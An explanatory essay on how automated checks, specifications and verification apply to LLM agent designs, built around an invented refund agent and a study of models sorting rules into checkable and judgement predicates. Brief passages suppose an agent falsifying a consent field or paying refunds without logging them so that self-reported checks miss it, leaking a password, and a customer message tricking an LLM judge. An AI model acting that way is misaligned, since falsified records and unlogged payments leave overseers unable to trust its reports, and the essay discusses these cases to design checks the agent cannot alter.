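# What automated checks can and cannot establish about an AI agent's design and its designers' intentions

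## What an agent's design contains and what it means for it to be correct

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions for jobs such as searching a database, sending a message or paying out money. People design an agent before running it by writing its instructions, choosing its tools and deciding what it may do without approval. A program can check some facts about that design with certainty, much as a compiler can detect a missing bracket in code. But the program cannot determine by itself whether the design is correct or matches what the designers intended.

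For years the word "agent" had no agreed meaning. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, recalls collecting 211 definitions on Twitter and settles on defining a large language model (LLM) agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". On each turn the model requests an action, the software around it executes the action, and the model reads the result before requesting the next one. The loop can stop when the goal is reached. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own path, from workflows, in which the model follows a path that developers coded in advance. Developers can combine the two by letting a model choose freely within a partly fixed sequence of steps.

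The software around the model greatly affects an agent's results. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) uses "harness" for everything an agent needs that the model does not supply. It cites a test of 50 mobile programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The comparison did not hold computing effort equal, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the harness, but it is still reason enough to examine the design as well as the model.

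### The parts that exist before a run

An agent's design is everything its designers fix before the agent runs: instructions, tool definitions, permissions, a workflow and rules. Other authors divide the same material differently. Gertler and colleagues list eight components, some of which handle retries and checkpoints, while OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three: the model, its tools and its instructions. There is no single program to check. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes the agent's "program" as scattered across prompts, tools, memories and workflows, in several languages, one of which is ordinary prose.

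Instructions are text that the model reads. Many software projects keep theirs in a file named AGENTS.md. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes developers using this file to record a project's constraints, its approval policies and the limits of the agent's role.

A tool definition gives the tool's name, its arguments and usually a description of what it does. One tool in Barke and Murali's examples is `issue_refund`, which takes an order number and an amount.

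Permissions determine which actions the agent may take automatically, which need someone's approval and which it may never take. Gertler and colleagues illustrate this with a research agent that works in a web browser. It searches and reads pages freely, but it needs the user's approval to sign in to a site, upload a file or submit a form.

The workflow is the order of the steps, including branches and stopping points. In *AgentSPEX* (2026), a language for specifying agents, the workflow is a structured text file with a name, a goal and a sequence of operations. Whoever writes the file can cap the number of tool calls in each step.

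Rules are conditions that the agent's behaviour must meet. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that websites publish such rules for visiting agents. One of its example rules forbids agents from clicking a button labelled "Post".

Some organisations may want much of this in one document. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Capability Contract" that lists the tools the agent may use, the accounts and write permissions that go with them, and the tools it must not use. The paper also treats human approval as an ordinary part of the design wherever an action is irreversible, regulated, ambiguous or high-impact.

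Instructions and permissions are easy to confuse because the same sentence can appear in both. If the instructions forbid the agent to delete files, the model may or may not comply. Gertler and colleagues describe this sort of guidance as context for the model that enforces nothing. A mandatory limit needs a control outside the model's discretion, such as software that blocks the delete command. Finding the prohibition in the instructions therefore establishes little about what the agent will do.

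Barke and Murali warn that some agents revise their own memory, plans or instructions while they work. A check made before the agent runs therefore applies only to the design as it stood then, and somebody has to repeat the check after a change.

### Checks, specifications and intentions

A deterministic check is a fixed procedure that requires no interpretation and always returns the same result for the same input. The software between the agent and the web page can check the rule about the "Post" button this way, by comparing each click with the name of the forbidden button. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* also gives a rule that the agent must not impersonate an administrator. A list of buttons cannot capture this rule, because an agent can impersonate someone in any number of ways, and whoever applies the rule has to interpret what the agent wrote.

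A specification is a statement of what the agent must do, precise enough to check a design or an action against. It need not be in a formal language, but people must give it the authority to determine what counts as correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes the philosopher Raymond Turner, for whom a statement becomes a specification "when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". For example, if a diagram of an agent's workflow is a specification and the two disagree, somebody has to fix the workflow, whereas they would redraw the diagram if it only described the workflow.

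Turner admits that this is an idealisation, because people also revise specifications, for instance when one turns out to misstate what the clients wanted. To find such a mistake, people must compare the specification with the intention, which is what the designers meant the agent to do, whether or not they wrote it down. In the encyclopedia's example, the intention behind a telephone app is to stop annoying calls from call centres, as customers want. The specification requires the app to keep a blacklist of numbers, update it every so many days, and block any incoming call from a number on the list. An app can do all of this and still let a call through when a call centre starts using a new number.

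### Four questions inside one

Someone who asks "is the design correct?" may be asking any of these:

1. Is the design well formed?
2. Does the design satisfy its specification?
3. Does the specification express the intention?
4. Is the intention a good one?

A design is well formed when its parts fit together. Every tool that the workflow calls has a definition, every call supplies the arguments that the definition requires, and no branch leads nowhere. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (2026) works this out for workflows. It represents a workflow as

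$$W = (A, S, M, B, E, G),$$

where $A$ is the set of agent roles, $S$ the state variables, $M$ the message types, $B$ the blocks of behaviour, $E$ the edges that carry one block's output to the next, and $G$ the guards. One rule is that the edges must form no cycle, so that a single step of the workflow cannot feed back into itself; feedback passes through the stored state and affects later steps only. A program can test a graph for cycles without any knowledge of what the workflow is for.

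That is also the weakness of such a test, because a well-formed artefact can have the wrong meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that when language models translate natural-language descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, the results mostly have valid syntax. On the one benchmark it cites, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. These were translations, not whole agent designs, and a different benchmark could give quite different figures.

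Whether a design satisfies its specification depends on what the specification contains. Barke and Murali consider a refund call with a genuine order number and an amount no larger than the order's total. Nothing is wrong with the call by itself, but if the specification forbids refunds until the returned goods have arrived, a workflow that allows the call before then violates the specification. They also describe a design whose prompt instructs the agent to issue refunds, although none of the agent's tools can show whether the goods came back. The prompt and the tool definitions each look harmless alone, and the fault appears only when somebody reads them together.

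A design can satisfy its specification and still do what nobody wanted. Barke and Murali imagine an email agent whose specification requires it to answer each message from a certain sender unless the address accepts no replies. The agent reads a message, leaks a password and then sends the reply. This fully meets the specification. The people who wrote it never stated that leaking passwords is bad, presumably because it did not occur to them that they had to.

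Long before language models, Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that a program can be proved correct and still fail to do what people intend. Writing for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, he asked what a proof of correctness would have been worth for a missile-warning system that had raised a false alarm in 1960. In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

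Requirements can be unsafe because the designers misstated what they wanted or because they wanted the wrong thing. In the first case, they need to rewrite the specification. The second case is different. For example, a company might want its cancellation process to be so tedious that customers give up. It could specify this precisely and build an agent that complies fully. The design would be well formed and satisfy its specification, and the specification would express the company's intention exactly. The objection is to the intention itself, so rewording the specification would not resolve it.

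### Verification and validation

Software engineers have standard terms for part of this, verification and validation. In 1984 Barry Boehm summarized verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" For an agent, verification means checking that a design or an action satisfies its specification. This includes checking well-formedness, if we treat the general rules of form as a small specification that every design shares.

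Validation means checking that the specification requires what people want. If those people are the designers, it means checking that the specification expresses their intention. The term is often used more broadly. NASA's software handbook describes validation as evaluating artefacts to ensure that they define the right behaviours, and it includes the expectations of customers and users among the things a product must meet. In this broader sense, validation can expose a bad intention, for example when customers object to something the designers sincerely wanted. But it does not settle whether an intention is good, since a policy that suits the designers and every customer may still break the law or harm someone else. It is clearer to use "validation" only for the comparison with what the designers meant, and to ask separately whether they should have meant it.

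A report that a design "passed verification", with no further detail, therefore leaves two of the four questions unanswered, and possibly more if the specification covered little.

### An invented refund agent

Refunds are a common example in writing about agents. Anthropic uses refund requests to illustrate routing, where a step in the workflow sorts incoming requests and sends each kind down its own path. OpenAI lists refund approval among the decisions that need nuanced judgement, and large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight. The following example, including the shop, is invented.

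An online shop runs an agent that issues refunds. A customer writes in with a complaint, and the agent reads it, looks up the order and proposes an amount. A router then sends small refunds straight to the refund tool and large ones to a member of staff, whose approval releases the money. The agent has three tools, one to look up an order, one to issue a refund and one to write to the refund log. Its permissions cover those three actions and nothing else in the shop's systems. Its instructions tell it to deal with complaints politely and to follow four rules:

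- R1: a refund above $200 needs a person's approval before the agent issues it.
- R2: every refund has an entry in the log.
- R3: refund only reasonable complaints.
- R4: the order must exist.

This design is well formed only if both paths out of the router end at a defined tool and the approval step passes on an order number and an amount in the form the refund tool requires.

One question is whether the design satisfies its specification, which here means the four rules. Checking R1 means finding out whether any path lets a refund of more than $200 reach the refund tool without approval, and so where exactly the router separates small refunds from large ones. Checking R2 means finding out whether any path bypasses the log. For R4, we need to know whether a lookup always comes before the payment and what happens when the lookup finds nothing. R3 is already difficult, because it is unclear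 what a fixed procedure could compare with the word "reasonable".

The rules may not express what the shop's owners meant. By $200, they may have meant a single payment or everything one customer receives for one order. R4 requires that the order exist, but the owners may also have meant that the person complaining must be the one who placed it. R1 accepts approval from any person, but they may have wanted it to come from someone who has read the complaint.

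Someone could also ask whether the policy the designers intended is a good one. They might question whether money should ever leave the shop without a person checking, or whether it is fair that a customer with a $250 claim waits for a member of staff while a customer with a $150 claim does not. The shop also pays the refunds, so it may be a poor judge of which complaints are reasonable.

The reviewer of this agent first separates the rules that a fixed check can settle from those it cannot. The reviewer then works out what a checker's pass, alarm or silence would prove, and runs the checks on the workflow and the written instructions. Next, the reviewer tests the rules against what the owners meant and asks the owners about anything only they can settle. The report gives a pass or a failure where the evidence supports one, and "undetermined" where it supports neither. If an automated verifier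 is to write the report, someone also has to find out whether it returns "undetermined" when it should.

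## Sorting the requirements a fixed check can settle from those it cannot

A single rule often mixes conditions that a program can check with conditions that somebody has to judge, so the reviewer breaks each rule into predicates and sorts them. A predicate is a single condition that is true or false of a design or an action. It is checkable if a fixed procedure over stated facts would return the exact answer without interpreting anything, weighing degrees or making a value judgement. Any other predicate needs judgement from a person or from an LLM judge, which is a language model asked to decide whether something meets a criterion stated in words.

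In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) uses this test and calls the predicates that meet it "decidable", by loose analogy with the mathematical term. Whether a predicate meets the test doesn't depend on how hard it is to judge. Counting the words in ten thousand emails is tedious, but a fixed procedure can do it. Anyone can tell that an email full of insults is rude, yet no fixed procedure defines rudeness.

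Rhodes gives the example of a one-sentence rule requiring a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two timestamps, skipping weekends and listed holidays. Deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement, because it depends on how much the conflict matters and the rule sets no threshold.

The program also needs a starting time for the deadline, so it cannot check compliance if the firm never recorded when the conflict arose. *Auditable Agents* (2026) allows for this by giving every machine-checkable rule three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record does not contain enough to decide. The reviewer therefore notes beside each checkable predicate which recorded facts the check needs.

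People sorted rules this way long before LLM agents. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) did it for the parts of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, that govern sending patients' information. One of their examples requires a records department to answer a patient's request as soon as feasible and within 30 days. A program can count the days, but a person has to judge whether the department answered as soon as feasible and whether its reply, which may be ordinary prose, contains what the patient asked for. A program could read the sender's label on the message, but the label may not match the contents. Garg and colleagues estimated that a program could settle every predicate in 17 of the 84 clauses on transmission, and at least 80% of the predicates in another 24.

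Unless the requirements are sorted first, evaluators have to give one verdict on a whole policy, and they do it badly. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several evaluators on a benchmark of customer-service agents. On compliance with the agents' policy, their weighted agreement scores ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, all below the 0.688 that always answering "compliant" would have scored. The paper recommends turning each clause into a predicate that a program can check against single events, and separating out the parts that are open to interpretation, but it leaves building such checks to later work.

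### Two ways to sort a predicate wrongly

Rhodes uses "over-claiming" to mean treating a predicate as checkable when it needs judgement. In the disclosure example, a program might clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict. The firm would then have a record of compliance with the materiality requirement, although nobody had assessed materiality. Under-claiming is the opposite error, such as paying for an LLM judge to compare two dates.

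Using a judge for a requirement that a fixed check could settle is expensive at scale, since a judge takes seconds and a check takes microseconds, but someone can count the calls and see the waste. Using a fixed check for a requirement that needs judgement saves money but leaves no trace of the mistake, because a pass from a bad check looks like any other pass, and the same check runs on every later case. A reviewer who is unsure whether a fixed check can settle a requirement should therefore treat it as needing judgement and accept the extra cost.

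### The refund agent's four rules

Broken into predicates, the invented shop's four rules look like this:

| Rule | Predicate | Facts that a check would need | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The amount is above $200 | The amount in the payment request | Checkable |
| R1 | An approval exists for this refund | The approval record | Checkable |
| R1 | A person gave the approval | The list of staff accounts | Checkable |
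| R1 | The approval came before the payment | Two timestamps | Checkable |
| R2 | The payment has a matching log entry | The payment record and the refund log | Checkable, depending on who writes the log |
| R3 | The customer made a complaint | The shop's inbox | Checkable |
| R3 | The complaint is reasonable | No stored fact settles this | Needs judgement |
| R4 | The order number is in the order database | The order database | Checkable |

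R1 needs four predicates because a refund can break it in several ways. The approval may be missing, come from another program, or arrive after the money has been sent.

R4 is a lookup once the agent has an order number. A customer who writes about "the blue kettle I bought in March" has not supplied one, so a model has to work out which order the customer means. The lookup is exact, but it won't detect that the model chose the wrong order. *VeriGuard* (2025), a system that verifies policy code before an agent runs, also depends on a model in this way. In its experiments, an LLM-based component fills in the arguments that the verified code receives.

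R3 shows that splitting a rule can isolate the judgement without removing it, but the shop can still limit the damage from a bad judgement. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, turns the request "Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice" into fixed conditions on the file and the recipient, plus one yes-or-no question to an LLM about whether the email faithfully summarizes the file. The LLM receives only those two texts. An action goes ahead only if it meets the fixed conditions and the LLM answers yes. If the shop used an LLM judge for R3 in this way and a customer's message tricked the judge into accepting an absurd complaint, a refund above $200 would still need approval and the order would still have to exist.

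### Rules and standards

Lawyers face a similar choice when they draft laws. They call a speed limit a rule, because its content is settled before anyone drives, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed a standard, because a court decides what it means when applying it to what somebody did. Kaplow argues in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply. An authority that expects to apply a law many times therefore has more reason to choose a rule.

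The shop could make the same trade with R3 by replacing "reasonable" with "reported within 30 days of delivery". A program can count the days, but it would then refuse a customer who spent those weeks in hospital and accept one who promptly makes a baseless complaint. The new wording is checkable because it sets a different requirement from the old one, and the owners would have to decide whether they accept the difference.

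Rhodes also cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in support of the boundary between checkable and judgement predicates. Hart's own distinction, though, is between cases under a single rule. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gives the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In Hart's account, a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases, where someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word applies.

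Lon Fuller replied with the example of a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that some citizens want to mount in the park as a memorial. The truck looks like a core case of a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule should exclude it. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller held that the language of a rule could never determine an outcome by itself.

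Even on Hart's more modest position, whether a cancelled order "exists" is a penumbral question, since it may still have a row in the shop's database. The lookup returns an exact answer only because somebody decided, perhaps without noticing, that having a row counts as existing. Similarly, R1 requires approval from a person, but the check tests only for approval from a staff account.

Even rules that look mechanical require such decisions. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* describes an experiment in which researchers asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits, using sensor data on a car's speed during a commute. According to Robohub, even this simple rule required considerations that no one had expected. Written agent policies leave similar gaps. One example in *NOMOS* (2026) is a rule that destructive actions require explicit confirmation from the user. This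 becomes checkable once somebody lists the destructive tools and defines confirmation, but the result is only as good as the list. As *ToolGuardian* (2026) puts it, "determinism is not the same as correctness". The reviewer should record each such decision next to the predicate so that the owners can dispute it.

### Asking models to do the sorting

A few people can sort four rules in an afternoon, but the job is much larger when the rules come from outside and apply to every action an agent takes. Rhodes, who works at Confidential Core AI, cites a count of over a million binding restrictions in the US Code of Federal Regulations, and a single firm may have to follow thousands of them. Rhodes tested the obvious shortcut, which is to show a model each predicate and ask whether a fixed check can settle it.

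The study used 832 predicates from six collections:

- 120 instructions from the benchmark IFEval, which programs can verify by design;
- 80 items from MT-Bench, where the quality of an answer is plainly a matter of judgement;
- 175 predicates from the EU AI Act;
- 56 from the guidance of FINRA, which regulates US brokers;
- 73 from the rules of a deployed credit agent;
- 328 invented ones with known answers.

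Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B each labelled every predicate without seeing the others' labels, and the instructions did not allow hedging. Repeating this with four versions of the instructions and two ways of rewording the predicates brought the total to about 22,000 model calls.

Rhodes measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

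$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two models agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at its usual rate. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. For instance, of the 231 predicates from regulatory text, GPT-4o labeled 41 checkable and Llama labeled 145 checkable, including 39 that both labeled checkable. Neither labeled the other 84 checkable, so they agreed on 123 predicates and $p_o = 0.532$. At those rates $p_e = 0.418$, and $\kappa$ is about 0.20.

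That was the lowest kappa of the six pairs. The others ranged up to 0.50 on regulatory text, whereas every pair scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the clear cases from IFEval and MT-Bench. The highest possible kappa falls when two labellers use a label at very different rates, and Rhodes notes that four of the six pairs reached 78% to 100% of the maximum their rates allowed. So the models disagreed in a consistent way. GPT-4o and Llama mostly agreed about the 41 predicates that GPT-4o accepted, but Llama also accepted about a hundred others.

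One might hope to pick the most cautious model and rely on it. On regulatory text that would be GPT-4o, which called only 1% of the judgement predicates checkable, although it also sent 74% of the checkable ones to a judge. Llama over-claimed on 37%. On the credit agent's rules, however, GPT-4o became the least cautious of the four:

| Model | Judgement predicates called checkable, regulatory text | Judgement predicates called checkable, agent rules |
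|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 46% |

Claude Opus over-claimed on 29% of the judgement predicates in the agent's rules. Every model moved in the dangerous direction on these rules. Rhodes's explanation is that agent rules look mechanical because they mention fields such as `customer_consent_logged`, which reads like a database column, so the models mistake the rules for lookups.

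The size of this effect is doubtful. Only 24 of the agent's 73 predicates counted as needing judgement, and the rule-set's grading scheme marked 20 of those as needing both a check and a judge. If the "both" group counts as checkable, four judgement predicates remain. GPT-4o got three of these wrong and Opus got one wrong. The order stays the same, but four predicates are very little evidence.

The labels for regulatory text have a different weakness, since a language model assigned them. Rhodes therefore repeated the measurement on 53 whole FINRA rules that one person had sorted without seeing any model's answers. Kappa was again low, between 0.34 and 0.48, and GPT-4o was again the most cautious. But this time all the models mostly under-claimed, sending 45% to 85% of the checkable rules to a judge, rather than erring in opposite directions. Rhodes attributes this to the use of whole rules,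 which seldom reduce to one fixed procedure. The evidence is therefore stronger for the disagreement than for the claim that the models' errors run in opposite directions.

#### Better instructions

To test whether the models disagreed because the question was vague, Rhodes gave them longer instructions with a decision procedure, boundary rules and eight worked examples. The share of predicates on which the four models disagreed fell by 30.9 percentage points on the EU AI Act and by 19.6 on FINRA. In all, 71 predicates went from contested to unanimous. The new consensus was right on 57.7% of these, up from 49.3% for the earlier majority vote, but calling all 71 checkable would have been right on 74.6%. Nearly all the errors were under-claims, so the longer instructions mainly made all four models more cautious.

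Eight different worked examples, all correct, changed about a third of the predicates that the models settled, and this time the new consensus was right on 75.9%. The longer instructions did not reduce disagreement on the agent's rules.

Rewording the predicates neutrally also changed some labels. When a fixed template changed the wording, Opus changed its label 33% of the time on contested predicates and 5% of the time on clear ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 7%. Llama instead changed its labels slightly more often on the clear predicates.

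The models are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, and the provider has since retired the version of Sonnet that Rhodes used. Rhodes also tested a small model, distilled from a larger one and trained to reason before answering, and it over-claimed on 92% of the judgement predicates in the agent's rules. The study gives a good reason to test a current model before letting it sort requirements, but little basis for predicting how well it would do.

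### Why agreement with a judge certifies nothing

When a model labels a predicate checkable and someone doubts it, a natural test is to write the check and compare its results with an LLM judge's on sample cases. If the two agree, using the check seems justified. Rhodes built this test first.

When the test required perfect agreement with the judge, it admitted 43 of 173 predicates from the EU AI Act, and 34 of the 43 (79.1%) were checkable according to the reference labels. However, the judge had returned the same verdict in every case for 16 of the 43, and a check can match such a judge without distinguishing between cases. Of the other 27 predicates, 18 (66.7%) were checkable. The rate in the pool they came from was 62.2%, so picking at random would have done nearly as well.

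The disclosure example shows why. Suppose the judge treats every mention of a conflict as the disclosure of a material one. A program that searches for the word "conflict" will then match the judge's verdict every time. This shows that the program reproduces the judge's verdicts, but deciding whether a conflict is material still takes judgement, and neither the program nor the judge has assessed that properly. A stricter threshold would only select programs that copy the judge more closely. The judge is also the same kind of model as those that proposed the predicate, so it is likely to miss the same things.

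Rhodes also tested whether a model's consistency could separate checkable predicates from those that require judgement. Rhodes had the model read the same facts five times, expecting its answers to vary where judgement was involved. They did not, and consistency separated the two groups no better than chance. For example, the model gave the same answer every time about whether the agent had offered advice on restructuring a debt, which is a matter of interpretation. The result fits the ordinary observation that people can be consistently wrong, but it is weak because only 20 predicates reached this test and the required output format may have suppressed variation.

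### COVER's four gates

Rhodes's alternative is a procedure called COVER, short for "corroborate then verify". Models only nominate predicates, and COVER tries first the ones that all four models call checkable. It then generates a check for each, made of named slots for facts and a fixed rule over those slots. A model fills the slots from the record of an action, and code applies the rule. Before the check may replace a judge, it has to pass four gates:

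1. Structure. The check must do more than read one slot and return its value. For R3, a slot named `complaint_is_reasonable` with the rule "pass if true" would hand the whole question to the model that fills the slot.
2. Groundedness. The slots must come from fields that the surrounding software produces and the agent cannot write. COVER computes the share of slots that meet this condition and compares it with a threshold.
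3. Sensitivity. Changing the value of some slot must change the result in at least one record. A check that passes everything fails here.
4. Invariance. The check must return the same result when a fixed procedure rewords the record without changing its meaning.

If $D$ is the set of test records, $c(x)$ the result of the check on record $x$, and $\rho(x)$ the reworded record, COVER measures invariance as

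$$v = \frac{|\{x \in D : c(x) = c(\rho(x))\}|}{|D|}$$

and requires $v$ to reach a threshold. A predicate whose check fails a gate goes to a judge. So does one whose check crashes or needs a field that the record lacks.

#### Fields the agent can write

The groundedness gate matters beyond COVER. One of the credit agent's rules forbids it to set `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. A check could easily read that field, but the agent writes it. If the agent set it to true without consent, the check would miss the violation because it would have only the agent's own record to go on.

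R2 has this flaw in the invented shop, where the agent writes the refund log with one of its tools. A check that took its list of refunds from the log would find an entry for every refund on the list, even if the agent had paid others without logging them. The list has to come from the payment provider. Even then, a matching entry shows only that the agent wrote something, and the stated reason for the refund may be false.

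The shop can fix this by having the refund tool write the log entry itself each time it pays, copying the amount and order number from the payment. The agent would then no longer need the tool that writes to the log, and a check could test R2 against two records that the agent cannot alter.

The same question applies to the other rules. If the agent calls the refund tool with an argument such as `approved=true`, a check on that argument establishes nothing about R1. The approval record has to come from the system where staff approve refunds. For R4, the checker should query the order database itself rather than accept the agent's statement that it did so.

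#### How well the gates work

Rhodes ran COVER on the credit agent's 73 predicates with 36 invented records of agent actions. The relevant measure is precision, the share of the admitted predicates that really are checkable. Unanimity among the four models had reached 97.0% on regulatory text, although it found only about a fifth of the checkable predicates there. On the agent's rules, where the models made the same mistakes, its precision was much lower:

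| Method, on the 73 agent predicates | Admitted as checkable | Wrongly admitted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models agree | 41 | 7 | 82.9% |
| COVER's gates | 20 | 3 | 85.0% |

The gates rejected five of the seven predicates that the models had wrongly agreed on, but only 27.4% of predicates skipped the judge, compared with 56.2% under unanimity. Rhodes wanted COVER to be more precise than unanimity while saving a similar number of judge calls, and reports that it did not achieve this.

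Even the gain in precision is uncertain. If COVER had admitted the agent's predicates at random, about 67% of them would have been checkable. COVER got 17 out of 20 right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 95%, a range that includes the 67% expected by chance. The reference labels add to the uncertainty, because if predicates marked "both" counted as checkable, unanimity would have at most four errors instead of seven, and its precision would be at least 90%.

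The gates also leave two gaps. A model still fills the slots, so it can misread a conversation and pass a false fact to a correct rule. A check may also cover only part of its predicate. One of the credit agent's obligations had three clauses, but the generated check tested only one. Rhodes concedes that the gates cannot detect this, because comparing a check with the full meaning of a rule would again require a judge. Still, the ban on fields that the agent can write does not depend on these figures, and a reviewer can adopt it without the rest of COVER.

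### How sorting errors compound

A rule's verdict can be wrong because of a single misplaced predicate. If each of $n$ predicates has the same probability $p$ of being in the right group, and the errors are independent, then all of them are right with probability $p^n$. Ten predicates at 97% each give

$$0.97^{10} \approx 0.74,$$

so about one set of ten in four contains an error. At 83%, close to the precision of the unanimous models on the agent's rules, the result is about 0.16.

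The formula makes the simplifying assumption that errors are independent, but the models in Rhodes's study clearly shared some. When errors cluster, more sets of ten are entirely correct than the formula predicts, but the sets that go wrong tend to contain several mistakes. Using more models from the same population does little to catch these mistakes, because the models make the same ones.

The shop has only eight predicates, so it can sort them by hand before the agent runs. A model can still propose the split, provided a person rechecks each predicate it calls checkable. Wrongly calling a predicate checkable would silently remove the judgement that the rule needs, while the opposite mistake would show up as a higher bill.

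## What a checker's pass, alarm or silence proves

When a program checks a predicate, the kinds of mistakes it can make determine whether a pass proves that the predicate holds and whether an alarm proves a fault.

A checker is sound if it never passes a design that lacks the property being checked, and complete if it passes every design that has the property. Suppose a sound checker examines 100 designs, 5 of which break R1, the invented shop's rule that a refund above $200 needs a person's approval. It raises an alarm about all 5 and about 10 of the 95 designs that follow the rule. All 85 designs it passes follow the rule, but 10 of its 15 alarms are false.

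| Checker | What a pass establishes | What an alarm establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Sound but not complete | The design has the property | Nothing certain, since it may be a false alarm |
| Complete but not sound | Nothing certain, since it may be a false pass | The design breaks the property |
| Sound and complete | The design has the property | The design breaks the property |
| Neither | Nothing certain | Nothing certain |

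Soundness and completeness are not very useful on their own, because a checker that rejects every design is sound and one that passes every design is complete. Some people who build bug-finding tools use the two words with their meanings swapped, so it is safer to ask what a tool can get wrong than whether it is sound.

A checker may also return neither a pass nor an alarm, because it ran out of time, crashed or reached something it could not analyse. This silence establishes nothing about the design, but people can easily mistake it for a pass. If a tool displays only alarms, a design it never finished checking looks the same as one that passed. A checker that is silent about some good designs isn't complete, although all its alarms may still be correct.

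### Why no checker can handle every program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what a checker can establish about programs in general. If a property depends only on how a program behaves, and some programs have it while others don't, then no checker can correctly decide for every program whether that program has the property.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. No program can do this in every case, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. If some program $H$ could, someone could write a program $D$ that reads a program's text, uses $H$ to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, $D$ would stop exactly when it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction.

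Now suppose that someone has a checker $C$ that always decides correctly whether a program obeys R1. They could use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program $M$ and any input $x$.
2. Write a new program $N$ that first runs $M$ on $x$, with no access to the refund tool, and then pays out $500 without approval.
3. If $M$ stops on $x$, then $N$ reaches the payment and breaks R1. If $M$ runs forever, $N$ never pays anything and obeys R1.
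4. Run $C$ on $N$. An alarm means that $M$ stops on $x$, and a pass means that it runs forever.

Since no program can solve the halting problem, $C$ cannot exist.

The refund argument works for any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. If a program that runs forever and does nothing has the property, let $Q$ be a program that lacks it. In step 2, $N$ then runs $M$ on $x$ and afterwards behaves like $Q$. If the program that does nothing lacks the property, the same argument applies to the opposite property, and deciding one would decide the other.

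Any checker for unrestricted programs must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no answer. Many compilers raise false alarms, rejecting a program that adds a number to a customer's name even if the faulty line can never run. Testers who run a program and watch for an unapproved refund never raise a false alarm, but until such a refund appears, they cannot tell whether one ever will.

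### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem only rules out a single checker that is right about every program. Someone can still prove that a particular program obeys R1, and the proof may be short. For example, a program with no access to the shop's money obeys R1 trivially.

The theorem also does not apply to properties of a program's text. Two programs can behave identically even though only one contains the name `issue_refund`, perhaps in a line that never runs, so whether the name appears is not a behavioural property. A simple search can determine whether it does. The theorem does not apply to a finite workflow graph either, because a checker can visit every step and branch.

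Designers can also restrict what they write so that a program can check it. ACCU's *Are “Safe” Computer Systems Possible?* explains that a specification language must give up some expressive power for a program to be able to test its specifications for consistency. For example, if a workflow language has no open-ended loops and every step finishes, every workflow written in it eventually stops. The shop could write its payment rules in such a language and leave the language model free to handle the conversation.

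In any case, an actual agent has limited memory and usually a cap on its steps. A deterministic machine with $b$ bits of memory has at most $2^b$ states. If it is still running after $2^b$ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. In principle, then, a procedure can find out whether it stops, and the obstacle is cost. With three tools and a limit of 20 calls, an agent that uses all of them can make

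$$3^{20} \approx 3.5 \text{ billion}$$

different sequences of calls, even before we count the amounts and the messages. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, cite a more extreme case from the computer scientist Albert Meyer. A machine that could decide the truth of certain simple formulas of up to a thousand bits would have to fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of protons.

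Checkers reduce the computation needed by leaving out detail. To check R1, a checker can ignore the text of every message and assume that the language model may choose any permitted tool call at any moment. If no sequence of choices leads to an unapproved payment above $200, then the choices the model makes cannot lead to one either. This keeps the checker sound, but it may raise alarms about sequences that the model would never choose. The method becomes useless if the assumptions are too broad. If a checker for a driverless car assumes that other drivers may do anything, it will find a possible crash in every design.

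### A proof concerns a description

A checker that leaves out detail examines a simplified description of the agent and its surroundings. Engineers call this a model, which has nothing to do with language models. What the checker proves has the form

$$(D \land E) \Rightarrow \varphi,$$

where $D$ describes the design, $E$ states the assumptions about its surroundings, and $\varphi$ is the property. In words, if the description and the assumptions are true, the property holds.

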